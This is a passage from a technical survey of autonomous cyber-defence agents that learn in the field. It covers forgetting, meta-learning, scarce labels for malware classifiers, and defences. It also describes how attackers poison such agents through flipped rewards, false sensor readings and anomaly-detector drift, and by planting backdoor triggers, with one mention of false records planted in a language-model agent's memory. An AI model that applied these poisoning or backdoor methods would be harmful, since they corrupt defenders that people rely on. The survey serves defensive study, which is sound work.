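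A network can also gradually lose its ability to learn anything new, a problem called loss of plasticity. One common cause is that parts of a heavily trained network stop responding to any input, so updates no longer change them. *Plasticine* (2025), a toolkit for studying the problem, states that it gets worse the more the environment changes. A defender facing many successive attackers would probably be affected, but this evidence comes from general reinforcement learning, including video games, not cyber defence. Loss of plasticity probably matters more for an agent that keeps learning for months than for one that adapts during a single intrusion. Holding the network close to its old policy to reduce forgetting also limits what it can learn.

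### Keeping old skills

Replay stores some old experience and mixes it into the new training. Keeping that experience relevant may be harder than storing it. In CAGE Challenge 2, a record of one step could fit in about 18 bytes, so a million steps would take 18 megabytes, though real logs are far larger. But if the network has changed since, the agent learns from old records how machines used to behave. PPO is also designed to train on experience from the current policy, so it cannot simply reuse old episodes as Q-learning can. The closest test in cyber defence is the retraining of KEEP, which practised against live copies of the old attackers instead of stored records and still lost some skill against them. An agent without an onboard simulator could not practise this way.

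Elastic weight consolidation, another common remedy, estimates which weights mattered most for old tasks and penalises changes to them. *Continual Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) found that it reduced forgetting but did not stop it, and that adjusting its settings made little difference. The paper also notes that the reported successes of such methods mostly come from simpler problems, such as recognising scrambled images of digits. *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues, 2026) tested three kinds of learner on parking a car in four layouts, one after another, and found that the results depended too heavily on the learners' settings. These tests involved machines under software control and had no opponent. Sylvester and de Lemos add that weight consolidation needs a clear boundary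 between tasks, which an attacker has no reason to provide.

Keeping a separate policy for each attacker, as CardiffUni does, prevents this kind of forgetting because training one policy doesn't change the others. But the agent must then choose the right policy, and each policy learns from less experience. King and colleagues found that a defender trained only on Meander did slightly worse against Meander than one trained on both attackers. In the first row of the table above, a defender with the penalty improved against Meander, from −27.94 to −23.31, while training on B-line. The extra 400,000 steps may have taught it something useful against both attackers, which a separate policy for Meander would not have learned.

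### Training in advance to adapt quickly

Meta-learning aims to shorten the learning an agent must do after deployment, though most of the learning still has to happen beforehand. MAML, a widely used version, looks for starting weights that let the agent improve a lot with little experience, even if it is not the best at any task before it adapts. It takes a candidate set of weights, trains the agent briefly from them on each of many practice tasks, and measures how well it then performs. It adjusts the starting weights to improve those later results, and repeats.

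Li and Zheng, in *Robust Moving Target Defense against Unknown Attacks*, apply this to a defender that keeps changing a system's configuration so that attackers aim at the wrong one. They argue that learning entirely online would need too many samples of real attacks, so their defender first practises against a pool of simulated attackers. Some of these respond to its policy in the most damaging way possible, while others ignore it. The defender then adapts to the real attacker from a few samples. Li and Zheng report that this works well even when the real attacker was not in the pool.

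*Meta-ATMoS+*, by Tsang, Salahuddin and colleagues, uses MAML to train an agent that moves suspect machines into a high-security part of a network. Earlier versions had to train on a separate practice network because training disrupted the real one. With a meta-learned starting point, the agent needed only a few rounds on the target network to perform about as well as one trained on a practice copy. Thomas and Tillyer compared three kinds of meta-learning with PPO in the PrimAITE simulator, and all three needed less experience than PPO to learn. But the practice tasks in both studies differed mainly in the network, so the results are evidence that agents can adapt quickly to a new network, but only indirect evidence that they can adapt quickly to a new opponent.

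All three also give the agent reliable feedback. Li and Zheng assume that the defender finds out at the end of every step whether the attacker got in. Tsang and colleagues train with machines already labelled as malicious or harmless, and suggest that in real use a human analyst could approve or reject each action. They cite a survey in which investigating an alert could take around half an hour. At that rate, an analyst would confirm about one outcome before the average intruder reached a second machine, and would need three hours to confirm the six outcomes in the Q-learning example.

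## What can an agent learn from when nobody confirms what was malicious?

The reward in CAGE Challenge 2 depends on how many machines the attacker controls, which can always be read from the simulator's state. A defender on a real network has to score its actions from what it can observe, and often nobody confirms whether it was right.

### Outcomes seen at once, later or never

The agent can check some outcomes immediately, such as whether a service still answers, a file it deleted is gone, or a program has stopped contacting an outside server. These checks are reliable but limited. If the file is gone, the deletion worked, but the file may have been harmless, or the attacker may have left another copy.

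In *CyberForce*, Feng, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues (2023) built a reward from such observations. They infected ten Raspberry Pi devices, small computers that served as radio sensors, with six malware samples. The agent on each device could choose from four responses, such as changing the device's network address or shuffling its system libraries. Two minutes after each response, the agent received +1 if an anomaly detector trained on the device's normal behaviour classified the device as normal, and −1 otherwise.

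The detector recognised over 99% of infections before any response, and it classified the device as normal over 99% of the time after a correct response. But for four of the six samples, it also classified the device as normal over 99% of the time after a wrong response, which therefore almost always earned the same +1 reward. Feng and colleagues conclude that the detector gives precise feedback, but these figures contradict that. They also report that the agent learned to choose correctly more than 98% of the time, and it is unclear how it could have learned this from these rewards.

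Other outcomes arrive late. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025 went undiscovered for a median of 14 days, and 122 days for espionage. At FOE-Dreamer's pace of one step every five seconds, an agent would make about 240,000 decisions in 14 days and then have to work out which of them had let the attacker stay. Attackers using a backdoor called BRICKSTORM remained for nearly 400 days, but organisations typically keep logs for only 90, so the record of the break-in would be gone by the time anyone discovered it.

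An agent never learns the outcome of some of its actions. If it deletes a suspicious program, it does not find out what the program would have done. If nobody ever discovers an intruder, the actions that missed it continue to look like successes. Kott and colleagues give an episode an empty value when the agent cannot judge the situation. This is safer than recording a zero, which is a perfect score under the CAGE formula, but an agent that leaves most episodes blank has little to learn from.

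### How malware classifiers age

Researchers have studied missing feedback most thoroughly in malware classifiers, which label files as malicious or benign. Files suit this research because researchers can date them, store them and check them again years later. The main difficulty is concept drift, in which changes in malware and ordinary software alter what distinguishes malicious from benign data over time. In the Windows malware that *LFreeDA* (Li and Bertino, 2025) collected during 2024, 27% to 50% of each month's families (groups of related malware) had not appeared the month before.

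A test that mixes old and new files hides this drift, because the classifier has already trained on files like those in the test. A fair test trains the classifier on earlier files and tests it on later ones. *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (Minnei, Manca and colleagues, 2026) did this with 1.5 million Windows files from 2017 and 2018. It measured the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged files that are malicious with the share of malicious files that the classifier flags. A classifier trained only on the first month averaged 66.3 out of 100 over the later months. One retrained every month with the correct label for every file averaged 91.4. Part of this gap may come from joining two collections that sampled files differently.

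Not all classifiers degrade this quickly. Alam, Piplai and Rastogi (2025), in *ADAPT*, found that one trained on Windows files from late 2019 still scored 99.2 in mid-2020 without updates. The same type of classifier, trained on Android apps from 2019, scored 44.9 from July 2020 onwards and missed about two-thirds of the malware.

Watching the error rate would reveal this decline, but *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) points out that this requires true labels immediately, and malware labels arrive late. *SEED* (Amalapuram, Shresta and colleagues, 2026) reports that an analyst can review about 80 files a day, and that labels from services that pool results from many antivirus programs can take weeks or months to settle.

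### Three ways to manage with few labels

A designer can use the available labels carefully, let the classifier label files itself, or look for features that change less over time. The table gives F1 scores from one study of each approach.

| Study and remedy | New labels | Test files | No updates | With the remedy | True labels for every file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minnei and colleagues: analysts label selected files | 10% of files | Windows, 2017–18 | 66.3 | 90.3 | 91.4 |
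| Alam and colleagues: classifier labels files itself | None | Android, 2020–21 | 44.9 | 57.1 | 68.3 |
| Li and Bertino: features adapt without labels | None | Windows, 2024 | About 68–70 | 79 | About 81–82 |

Labelling a tenth of the files recovered nearly all of the lost performance in one study, while self-labelling recovered about half in another. The studies used different files and classifiers, so their scores can't be used to rank the remedies.

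An agent can ask analysts to label some files. An early system, Transcend, flagged doubtful predictions for experts to review. Active learning goes further by choosing the files whose labels should improve the classifier most. BADGE, the selection method that did best overall for Minnei and colleagues, picks files that would change the classifier a lot and that differ from one another.

The choice of which files to label matters most when labels are scarce. With labels for 1% of the Windows files, BADGE scored 78.3 and random selection 76.7. Choosing the files the classifier was least certain about scored only 68.3, perhaps because a small batch of such files is unrepresentative. With labels for 10%, choosing the least certain files scored 90.4, about four points more than random selection.

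Ten per cent is still a lot of work. If the files were spread evenly over the two years, it would mean about 6,250 labels a month, which would take one analyst 78 days. The experiment also assumed that labels were correct and available at each update. Because labels can later change, Amalapuram and colleagues wait 1, 3 or 11 months before adding examples with uncertain labels to the store that the classifier revisits. Waiting longer improves the labels but slows learning.

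**Trusting confident guesses.** A label that the classifier assigns itself is called a pseudo-label. DroidEvolver, an early Android system, updated itself this way. As Alam and colleagues recount, a later study found that its performance collapsed when tests used a realistic proportion of malware. Their own method, ADAPT, adds several safeguards to each monthly update:

1. It labels a file only if its confidence exceeds a cutoff. Malware and benign files have separate cutoffs, which move with the average confidence for each class.
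2. It makes altered copies of files by swapping in features from others of the same class, and discards any copy that the classifier would label differently.
3. It blends pairs of files and their labels, which discourages overconfidence.
4. It retrains the classifier on all of these together with the original labelled files.

ADAPT still missed 57% of the malware among the Android apps in the table. It also used some new labels, because the researchers chose its settings using six months of labelled apps from after the training period.

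Minnei and colleagues found that simpler pseudo-labelling was worse than leaving the classifier unchanged. On the Windows files, F1 fell from 66.3 to 60.3 when the classifier labelled the 10% of files about which it was most confident, and to 56.1 when it labelled 80%. ADAPT's safeguards probably explain part of the difference, but they did not guarantee a gain. When ADAPT used a random forest, as Minnei and colleagues did on Windows files, it scored slightly below an unchanged classifier on both of its Windows collections. Pseudo-labels were most useful when analysts also labelled a few of the files, less than about 2%.

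**Adapting the features.** Li and Bertino train one neural network to turn files into features and another to predict from those features whether a file is old or new. The first network is trained to make the second predict wrongly while still separating malware from benign files in the old, labelled collection. Ideally, the resulting features identify malware in both old and new files.

The method then labels the new files, and 79.8% of these labels are correct. It keeps a label only if the classifier is at least 95% confident and the file looks typical of its predicted class. This leaves 61% of the files, and 88.2% of their labels are correct. The method then trains a final classifier on these files and the old ones. This classifier was about as accurate as an earlier method that had 300 true labels for new files.

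The method assumes that the new files belong to known classes, and it worked best when each class had at least 244 new files. In a test on seven malware families, some of which had far fewer files, it reached only 52.9% accuracy and did worse than a method given ten true labels per class. The benign files in the main test also had no dates, so the test provides little evidence about changes in ordinary software. *MADCAT* (2025) adapts a trained detector to unlabelled files at the moment of use, which is closer to what an agent in the field would need, but it also relies partly on pseudo-labels.

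### How self-labelling compounds an error

Suppose a classifier classifies each file by the training files that share its main features, and labels a new file itself when it is at least 90% confident. Among 100 training files with one set of features, 92 are benign and 8 are malicious. A new malware family with the same features then appears, adding 100 files a month.

| | Files labelled benign | Files labelled malicious | Confidence that the next one is benign |
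|---|---|---|---|
| Before the family appears | 92 | 8 | 92% |
| After one month | 192 | 8 | 96% |
| After two months | 292 | 8 | 97.3% |

The classifier has been wrong 200 times and has become more confident. The number of correctly labelled examples needed to bring the odds to even has risen from 84 before the family appeared to 284 after two months. If its initial confidence had been 85%, the classifier would have left the new files unlabelled and the error would not have grown. A confidence cutoff therefore does not protect against the classifier's most confident mistakes, and an attacker could provoke such mistakes deliberately.

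Marking pseudo-labels as unconfirmed makes the damage easier to repair. Once an analyst identifies the family, the system can find that family's 200 mislabelled files and correct their labels together. Then 208 of the 300 files would be labelled malicious, and the classifier would estimate a 69% chance that the next file is malicious.

### Learning from other agents

An agent may be able to learn from another agent that has already met the malware. In CyberForce, devices sent their neural networks to a central server, which combined them and sent back the shared network. With ten devices, this network reached 96% accuracy after 400 episodes per device, compared with 1,300 for a single learner. That cut the training time by about two-thirds, although the ten devices used 4,000 episodes in total. At two minutes per verdict, even 400 episodes would take more than 13 hours on a live device.

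Combining networks can also lose knowledge that only some devices have. Krum, a rule designed to resist corrupted contributions, keeps the one network most similar to the others. When four of the ten devices had never encountered a malware sample called Jakoritar, Krum's shared network never chose the right response to it, while simple averaging produced a network that chose correctly 99.5% of the time. With 20 devices, eight of which had not encountered it, Krum's network chose correctly 98.5% of the time and the averaged network 45.5%. A designer therefore cannot assume that either rule will preserve such knowledge.

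If ten devices use the same kind of anomaly detector, all ten may make the same mistake and report that a useless response worked. An agent receiving these reports would need to know how each device reached its conclusion before counting them as ten separate confirmations.

To use a neighbour's alert, an agent also has to trust the sender. Kott and colleagues require agents to authenticate one another before they cooperate, and let an agent ignore an alert. Authentication confirms who sent a message, but an authenticated agent can still be mistaken or compromised by malware.

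Jamming limits how much agents can share. In CAGE Challenge 4, a later competition in which each defender sees only part of the network, a defender can send eight bits per step. King and colleagues use one bit to report a compromise and another to confirm that there is a message, so that a missing message is not mistaken for a report of no compromise. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025) uses some of the bits for the sender's security level and others for the source of suspicious activity. *Learning to Communicate in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2025) reports that agents exchanging single bits outperformed agents that needed information about the whole network. Such messages can warn a neighbour, but they are too short to explain which response worked and why.

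### From judging files to choosing responses

Several practices used with classifiers also apply to defenders. Developers can test an agent on attacks newer than those it trained on, keep unconfirmed outcomes separate from confirmed ones, and reserve analysts' time for the cases most likely to change the policy. *DRMD* (2025), which applies reinforcement learning to malware detection, also describes quarantining doubtful files for inspection instead of classifying them. A defender can similarly isolate a suspect program if the mission can continue without it.

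But a file stays the same while it waits for an analyst, whereas an agent's response changes the network. Restoring a machine may erase the evidence of whether it needed restoring. Even if the agent correctly learns that a program was malicious, it still does not know whether it should have deleted the program, diverted it or waited. Classifiers can also retrain on thousands of files a month, while an agent defending a vehicle may meet a new piece of malware only once.

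For a defender, the nearest equivalent of asking an analyst for a label is to spend effort on a closer look. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) studies agents whose actions earn rewards that they may not see. In one example, an agent can press a button that reveals its rewards but incurs a penalty. It has to press the button to learn the best route, but afterwards it does better without pressing it, because rewards count even when unseen. For a defender, the equivalent might be a thorough inspection of one machine, such as *Analyse* in CAGE Challenge 2, which uses up a step. A defender has to keep checking from time to time, though, because the attacker may change.

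*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) also considers rewards that no action can reveal, and looks for the policy that does best under the worst assumption about them. For a defender, the worst assumption about a machine that shows no sign of intrusion is that an attacker controls it. An agent that always assumed this would keep restoring healthy machines. A designer could moderate this assumption with an estimate of how often intrusions go unnoticed, perhaps from exercises in which the organisers know where the attacker was.

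## How can an attacker corrupt what the agent learns?

Feedback can mislead an agent by accident, but an attacker who knows that the agent is learning can also mislead it deliberately. Suppose the agent isolates a suspect computer and then checks whether this stopped the malware. The attacker could alter the agent's stored record of the outcome, or falsify sensor readings, for example by making a second infected computer report that it is clean. Or the malware on the second computer could pause its activity for a while. Every reading and record would then be accurate, but the agent would still learn that isolating one computer had been enough.

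Malware might be able to fool a defender like CyberForce just by pausing. The defender's reward depends on whether the device looks normal two minutes after a response, so a useless response could earn the full reward if the malware paused for those two minutes. In the earlier Q-learning example, six faked outcomes would make the agent stop choosing isolation, just as six real ones did.

All of these are poisoning, because they change what the agent does later. Evasion exploits the policy's existing weaknesses without changing the policy. The attackers that Potteiger and colleagues trained against KEEP used evasion. Restoring a saved policy undoes poisoning if the copy predates the attack, but it doesn't prevent evasion. Attackers can't poison an agent in the field if it learns nothing there, but it remains open to evasion for as long as it is deployed.

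### Flipped rewards and false readings

*Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Defence in Software-Defined Networking* (Han, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2018) was among the first papers to measure how poisoning affects a network defender. The network had 32 nodes and 48 links, and a central controller could reconfigure all of it. The attacker began with three nodes and tried to reach a critical server. The defender saw 80 bits, which showed whether each node was compromised and whether each link was on. It had 68 possible actions: isolating and patching any node, reconnecting any node, three options for moving the server, and doing nothing.

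The researchers trained one defender with DDQN, a form of Q-learning that uses neural networks, and another with A3C, which learns a policy and an estimate of how good each situation is. Without interference, the DDQN defender kept 21 nodes uncompromised and connected to the server, and the A3C defender kept 20.

In the first attack, the researchers reversed the sign of the reward in up to 5% of the DDQN defender's experiences, so that a good outcome counted as a bad one. They picked the rewards whose reversal would most increase the defender's prediction error. The attack delayed learning, sometimes by a lot, but the defender still found the best actions.

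Simple arithmetic suggests why reversing 5% of the rewards might have so little effect. If the reversals were random, an action with an average reward of r would appear to earn 0.95r − 0.05r = 0.9r. Every action's average reward would shrink by 10%, so the best action would still look best. Han and colleagues did not choose the reversals at random, but they chose them to cause large errors in general rather than to teach the agent a particular wrong policy.

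A more selective attacker could do more with the same 5%, because 5% of all experiences may be every experience the agent has of one important action. Huang and colleagues describe a limit on the effect of false rewards in Q-learning:

(largest change in any Q value) ≤ (largest change in any reward) / (1 − g)

With a discount g of 0.9, changing rewards by up to 0.1 can move an estimate by at most 1. With g = 0.99, it can move an estimate by up to 10, so the limit gives less protection to an agent that plans further ahead. Huang and colleagues also report that an attacker with almost complete knowledge of the learning process can change the policy in many states by corrupting the reward in only one. In another experiment they describe, slight changes to stored rewards steered a simulated vehicle to a position the attacker had chosen.

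Han and colleagues' other attack falsified the state the defender observed. At each step, the attacker made one healthy node appear compromised (a false positive) and one compromised node appear healthy (a false negative), choosing the two nodes to make the defender's preferred next action look as unattractive as possible. The average number of nodes preserved fell from 21 to 3.3 for DDQN and from 20 to 4.9 for A3C.

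False readings therefore did much more harm than false rewards, but the comparison is uneven because the attacker falsified the readings in every experience and the rewards in only one in twenty. A false reading also affects the defender's next action, regardless of what the defender learns from it. The experiment does not separate this immediate effect from the lasting effect on the policy, so some of the loss may be closer to evasion than to poisoning.

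The researchers then made the attack harder to carry out:

- **Fewer nodes.** They allowed the attacker to use only two nodes as false positives and two as false negatives. On average, the defenders still preserved fewer than half as many nodes as they did without an attack. Restricting the false negatives weakened the attack more than restricting the false positives, so the attacker evidently gains a lot from choosing which compromised machines to hide.
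- **No access to the defender's model.** The attacker trained a substitute and used it to choose the false readings. This was only slightly less effective, even when the substitute used the other learning algorithm. Keeping the model secret would therefore have given little protection.
- **Less time.** The attacker falsified readings only in the first three steps of each episode. The attack became weaker in every case but still worked. The trained defenders needed only four isolations to contain the attacker, though, so three steps may cover most of the decisions that matter.

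An attacker who knew the defender's final sequence of best actions, and tried to prevent exactly those, did more damage, especially to DDQN.

Han and colleagues also tried adversarial training as a remedy. This usually means adding deliberately corrupted examples to the training data. In their version, they raised the defender's reward by 5%, up to a maximum of 1, whenever it chose an action deliberately and the reward was positive. They reasoned that early in an attack the defender's preferred action is probably still the right one, so a small bonus would counteract the pressure to abandon it. The bonus made the DDQN defender much less vulnerable to the attack with restricted nodes.

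They call this result preliminary, and they did not test an attacker who knew about the bonus. The remedy also depends on the agent's existing habits being good. If the opponent really had changed, the bonus could make the agent keep a habit that still earned some reward but was no longer the best choice.

### Misleading a defender without touching its data

Molina-Markham, Winder and Ridley (2021), in *Network Defense is Not a Game*, object that attacks like these assume too powerful an attacker. To change a defender's rewards or observations directly, an attacker would have to alter network traffic and the logs on each machine, which ordinary protections such as encryption can prevent. They consider it more realistic for an attacker to mislead the defender through its own behaviour or to interfere with the defender's actions. For example, blocking an isolation command could teach the defender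 that isolation does not work.

Their evidence comes from an earlier paper by Molina-Markham, Miniter and colleagues (2021), *Network Environment Design for Autonomous Cyberdefense*. The attacker in this experiment searches a ten-node network for a sensitive file and tries to steal it. The defender can isolate a machine or move it into a honey network, an imitation network that contains a fake copy of the file. The defender earns more for trapping the attacker than for isolating it, and loses points for disturbing machines that are behaving normally. It observes counts of events such as file transfers, logins, failed requests and searches of a machine's contents.

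The researchers first trained defenders with three learning algorithms against an attacker that used only known techniques. Some combinations of algorithm and settings failed even against this attacker. Over about 120,000 training episodes, the best combinations learned to let the attacker steal the fake file, and their average reward approached 1.

The researchers then kept one of the successful algorithms and its settings, but let the attacker mix in actions that ordinary users also take, such as sending a file from one machine to another. The attacker now stole the file most of the time, and the defender failed to learn a suitable policy, even though nobody had edited its rewards or observations.

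This supports the claim that behaviour alone can defeat a learning defender, but it does not show how. The defender may have learned something false from the harmless actions, or those actions may simply have made the attacker harder to tell apart from users, which would be closer to evasion. Testing the defender afterwards against an attacker that did not use deception would have helped to distinguish between these explanations. The defender also appears to have faced deception from the start of training, so the experiment does not show that deception can undo a good policy the defender already has.

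The attacker in this experiment did not calculate which harmless actions would mislead the defender most. Molina-Markham and colleagues suggest it might do so by working out which observations would push the policy in the desired direction, then searching for behaviour likely to produce them. They leave a full study to later work.

Theory suggests that such an attacker could be effective. Huang and colleagues describe work on "environment poisoning", in which an attacker changes what happens after an agent's actions instead of falsifying reports about it. The attacker could teach the agent a policy of their choice by altering only a few transition probabilities. The original method required complete knowledge of the agent's environment, but later versions need much less. These results come from general reinforcement learning, and an attacker on a real network can change only some of the probabilities.

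### Do protected logs help on a compromised machine?

Encryption and digital signatures protect a log entry only after a program has written it. If malware controls the program, it can write a false entry that still carries a valid signature. Similarly, in Molina-Markham and colleagues' framework, malware on a compromised machine can replace real programs with fake ones, so that a user's file transfer fails. The defender counts such failures as evidence, and the count would be misleading even if the log were perfectly protected.

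In Han and colleagues' restricted attack, the two nodes that the attacker hid were among the three it had controlled from the beginning, against both learning algorithms. Those machines' reports would be the easiest for it to falsify, even on a network with protected logs. The two nodes it falsely reported as compromised were not among the three, so that half of the attack would be harder. The attacker might still have managed it through its behaviour, for instance by sending suspicious traffic to a healthy machine.

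Protected logs prevent the attacker from altering reports by machines it has not captured and old entries already stored elsewhere. A switch, or a monitor running beneath the operating system, can also provide observations that malware on the machine does not control. Molina-Markham and colleagues' framework can collect observations from beneath the simulated machines, and their experiment assumes that the attacker cannot compromise the network's switches or its controller. Their case against direct tampering is reasonable under that assumption.

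An agent on an isolated vehicle may have no such outside view. If it stores its experience on the computer it is defending, malware with root access might be able to edit it directly, including the recorded actions and rewards. Training the agent in a laboratory at least keeps the training data away from the battlefield.

In *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026) assume an attacker between these extremes, who controls some of the machines and can drop, delay, repeat or invent the readings they send. This attacker can also poison part of the historical logs. They are concerned that ambiguous readings will make a defender overreact and disrupt the network it protects. The attacker can cause this with false alarms, without needing to hide.

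### Shifting the agent's idea of normal

Many agents rely on an anomaly detector, and an attacker can also exploit a detector that keeps updating its model of normal behaviour. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) analyses one of the simplest kinds. This detector represents each piece of traffic as a point, averages n earlier points to find a centre, and flags any point more than a fixed radius from that centre. Each point it accepts becomes part of the average.

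Suppose an attack lies just outside the detector's radius. The attacker can first send harmless traffic that lies just inside the radius, in the same direction. The detector accepts this traffic, and its centre moves slightly towards the attack. After enough repetitions, the detector classifies the attack as normal.

If the detector always averages n points, each accepted point can move the centre by at most 1/n of the radius. After i such points, the centre has moved by i/n. A detector that never forgets moves less each time, because each new point joins a larger average. Its total movement is at most ln(1 + i/n). Starting with 1,000 ordinary points, the attacker needs at least this many of its own:

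| Distance to move the centre | Detector that keeps 1,000 points | Detector that never forgets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 of the radius | 180 | About 197 |
| 1 radius | 1,000 | About 1,720 |
| 3 radii | 3,000 | About 19,100 |

A long memory greatly increases the number of points an attacker needs to shift the detector far, but it also keeps the detector from adjusting to legitimate changes in traffic. It barely helps against attacks that already look nearly normal. Kloft and Laskov measured 20 kinds of web attack against real web requests, and all of them lay between 0.06 and 0.18 of a radius outside the boundary. At that distance, the attacker needs only about 9% more points against a detector that never forgets.

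They also tested a detector in which each new point replaces the stored point most similar to it, which should preserve variety. The centre moved about half as fast as in the simplest version, but every attack eventually succeeded. With 250 stored requests, the attacker had to replace at most 35% of them, or about 88.

These figures assume that all the new traffic comes from the attacker. Ordinary traffic pulls the centre back. If the attacker supplies a share v of the traffic and has already moved the centre by D radii, its points push the centre forward at a rate proportional to v, while ordinary points pull it back at a rate proportional to (1 − v) × D. The two balance when

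D = v / (1 − v)

An attacker with 5% of the traffic can therefore move the centre by only about 0.05 of a radius on average, however long the attack lasts. According to Kloft and Laskov's measurements, the 20 attacks would need between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic. They simulated one attack predicted to need 15.2%, and it failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%.

An attacker would need a lot of resources to supply 15% of the traffic to a busy public website. But on a vehicle with five equally busy computers, one captured computer supplies 20%, and malware can raise that share by making the computer send more. The formula also assumes that the detector keeps accepting all ordinary traffic. If the centre moves far enough for the detector to reject some of it, ordinary traffic pulls the centre back less strongly, and the attacker can move it further.

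A corrupted detector can also corrupt the agent's policy. In CyberForce, the detector's output determines the reward. If a detector used this way kept updating and learned to classify malware as normal, the agent could learn to prefer responses that left the malware running. An attacker could then corrupt the rewards without access to the agent's records, although nobody appears to have tested a cyber-defence agent that combines detector-based rewards with a detector that keeps updating.

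### Hidden triggers

More recent research focuses on backdoors. A backdoored agent behaves normally until it observes a trigger, a pattern the attacker has chosen, and then does what the attacker wants. Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the backdoor unless it includes the trigger.

In *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2024) attacked several agents, including a defender for CAGE Challenge 2. They aimed to make this defender do nothing whenever it observed the trigger. Earlier backdoor attacks wrote extreme rewards into the training data, which a simple check on the permitted range would catch. Their attack keeps every reward within the range already seen. It also falsifies the stored actions, so that the good result of a useful action appears to have come from doing nothing.

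| Share of training steps poisoned | How often the trigger made the defender do nothing |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 30.6% |
| 1% | 93.2% |

With 1% of steps poisoned, two earlier attacks reached only 5.6% and 0.1% under the same limits on rewards. The new attack stayed below 5% without the falsified actions, so it depended on them. Results varied widely between the five training runs, with a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points at both levels.

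Of the seven environments, CAGE Challenge 2 was one of the two hardest to poison. Rathbun and colleagues suspect this is partly because it has many actions and doing nothing is always a poor choice there. They measured how often the trigger controlled the defender's action, not how much damage an attacker could do in the meantime. A defender may recover from doing nothing for one step, but may lose the operational server if it observes the trigger continuously.

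The attacker must be able to read and edit states, actions and rewards after each training episode, before the agent learns from them. Someone who had broken into the developer's training system might have this access. Malware in the defended network usually would not, unless the agent learns in the field and stores its experience where the malware can reach it.

*Plan2Cleanse* (2026) describes other backdoor attacks from general reinforcement learning, which assume different kinds of access:

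| Attack | What the attacker must be able to do |
|---|---|
| BackdooRL | Influence training so that a sequence of moves by an opponent becomes the trigger |
| Supply-chain backdoor | Provide an agent or part of the environment with which the victim trains |
| TrojanentRL | Alter the store of recent experience from which the agent learns |
| InfrectroRL | Change the weights of a finished network, without any training data |

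The last of these involves no corrupted feedback, so checking what the agent learns from would not prevent it. BackdooRL is especially relevant to cyber defence because its trigger is a sequence of actions. Once the backdoor is in place, an attacker could activate it by carrying out those actions where the defender could observe them, without tampering with the defender's sensors.

Other triggers may be harder to produce. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026), a study of robots, points out that a real attacker can usually manipulate only part of what an agent observes. In CAGE Challenge 2, an attacker who could influence the readings from two machines could use eight of the 52 observation bits to form a trigger, and the defender's actions might change some of those eight. The robot study still found a backdoor that worked on a physical robot under such limits.

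An attacker can also plant false records in a language-model agent's memory for the agent to retrieve later, as *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes.

The evidence about learning defenders still comes from laboratories. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (2026), an audit of CAGE Challenge 4, reports no known defender in production whose response policy came from reinforcement learning. Real attackers have therefore had little reason to develop ways to corrupt what a defender learns, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that such attacks would fail.

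## How can learning be protected against corrupted feedback?

A designer can check feedback before the agent learns from it, limit how much the feedback can change the agent, or test the changed policy before the agent uses it. All of these make poisoning harder, but most also make the agent adapt more slowly when its opponent really has changed.

### Checking feedback before learning from it

Huang and colleagues identify rewards, observations and action commands as three signals that an attacker can corrupt. Each needs its own check. The agent can recalculate rewards from raw observations instead of trusting a stored value. It can compare a computer's report with what a network switch recorded about that computer. After ordering an isolation, it can check from another machine that the connection has closed, so that it doesn't conclude that isolation is ineffective when the command was blocked.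 If the attacker jams the feedback, the agent should record the outcome as unknown, not as a success.

Authenticated logs don't stop malware from writing false entries on a machine it controls, so the agent also needs a limit on how much it learns from any one machine. Equal quotas would stop malware from raising its share of the traffic by sending more, but they protect a large network much better than a small one. On a vehicle with five computers, a captured computer would still supply 20% of the traffic, enough for any of Kloft and Laskov's 20 web attacks to get past an anomaly detector. With 20 computers, it would supply 5%, too little for any of those attacks.

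Even perfect records would not expose malware that pauses for two minutes after each response. The agent could treat a good outcome as provisional and check again at a random later time. The malware would then have to stay quiet longer, but the agent would also have to wait longer to learn.

### Reversing false readings

If false readings get through, the agent can try to identify them. In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Autonomous Computer Network Defence*, Han, Hubczenko and colleagues (2019) tested this on an emulated network of 100 nodes. The defender received readings for the whole network, but the attacker could map only 34 or 51 nodes. When the attacker could map 51 nodes, the defender's best plan was to isolate five nodes in sequence, which preserved 82 of the 100.

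As in the 2018 experiment, the attacker falsified readings during training to make the defender's best next action look as bad as possible. This time it had to choose which readings to falsify by using a substitute defender, trained only on the part of the network the attacker could see. In the strongest version, the attacker falsified up to four readings per step, making two healthy nodes look compromised and two compromised nodes look healthy. The defender then lost the critical server in almost 100% of runs.

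The **inversion defence** runs the attacker's search backwards:

1. The defender takes the new observation, which may be false, and finds the action it currently values most.
2. It flips the reading for each node in turn and recalculates the value of that action.
3. It keeps the flips that raise the value most, up to a set number in each direction.
4. It learns from the corrected observation, with or without the original.

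The defence cut the share of runs in which the defender lost the server to less than 30% on average. It worked whether the defender assumed one, two or three false readings of each kind, when the true number was two. Without an attack, the defender usually still learned the best actions. However, searching all 100 nodes at every step slowed training significantly.

The method assumes that the attacker falsifies the readings of some nodes to discredit the best action. Han and colleagues did not test it against an attacker who anticipated the correction. The attacker discredits the action that was best before the tampering, but the defender restores the one that looks best afterwards. If the false readings have already changed the ranking, the correction could strengthen the wrong action.

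A more serious problem for an agent learning in the field is that inversion treats readings as suspect when they make the preferred action look bad. True readings also do this when the opponent changes, so the defence could erase the evidence of the change. The experiment did not include such a change, but it did test the defence on an agent that protects a network, which is rare in this research.

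### Limiting how far outcomes can move an estimate

Suppose an agent judges isolation by the mean of the last 21 outcomes, each worth 0.8, and the next-best response is worth 0.6. An attacker makes four of the 21 outcomes look like −1. The mean falls to 0.46, so the agent abandons isolation. The median, the middle value when the outcomes are sorted, stays at 0.8.

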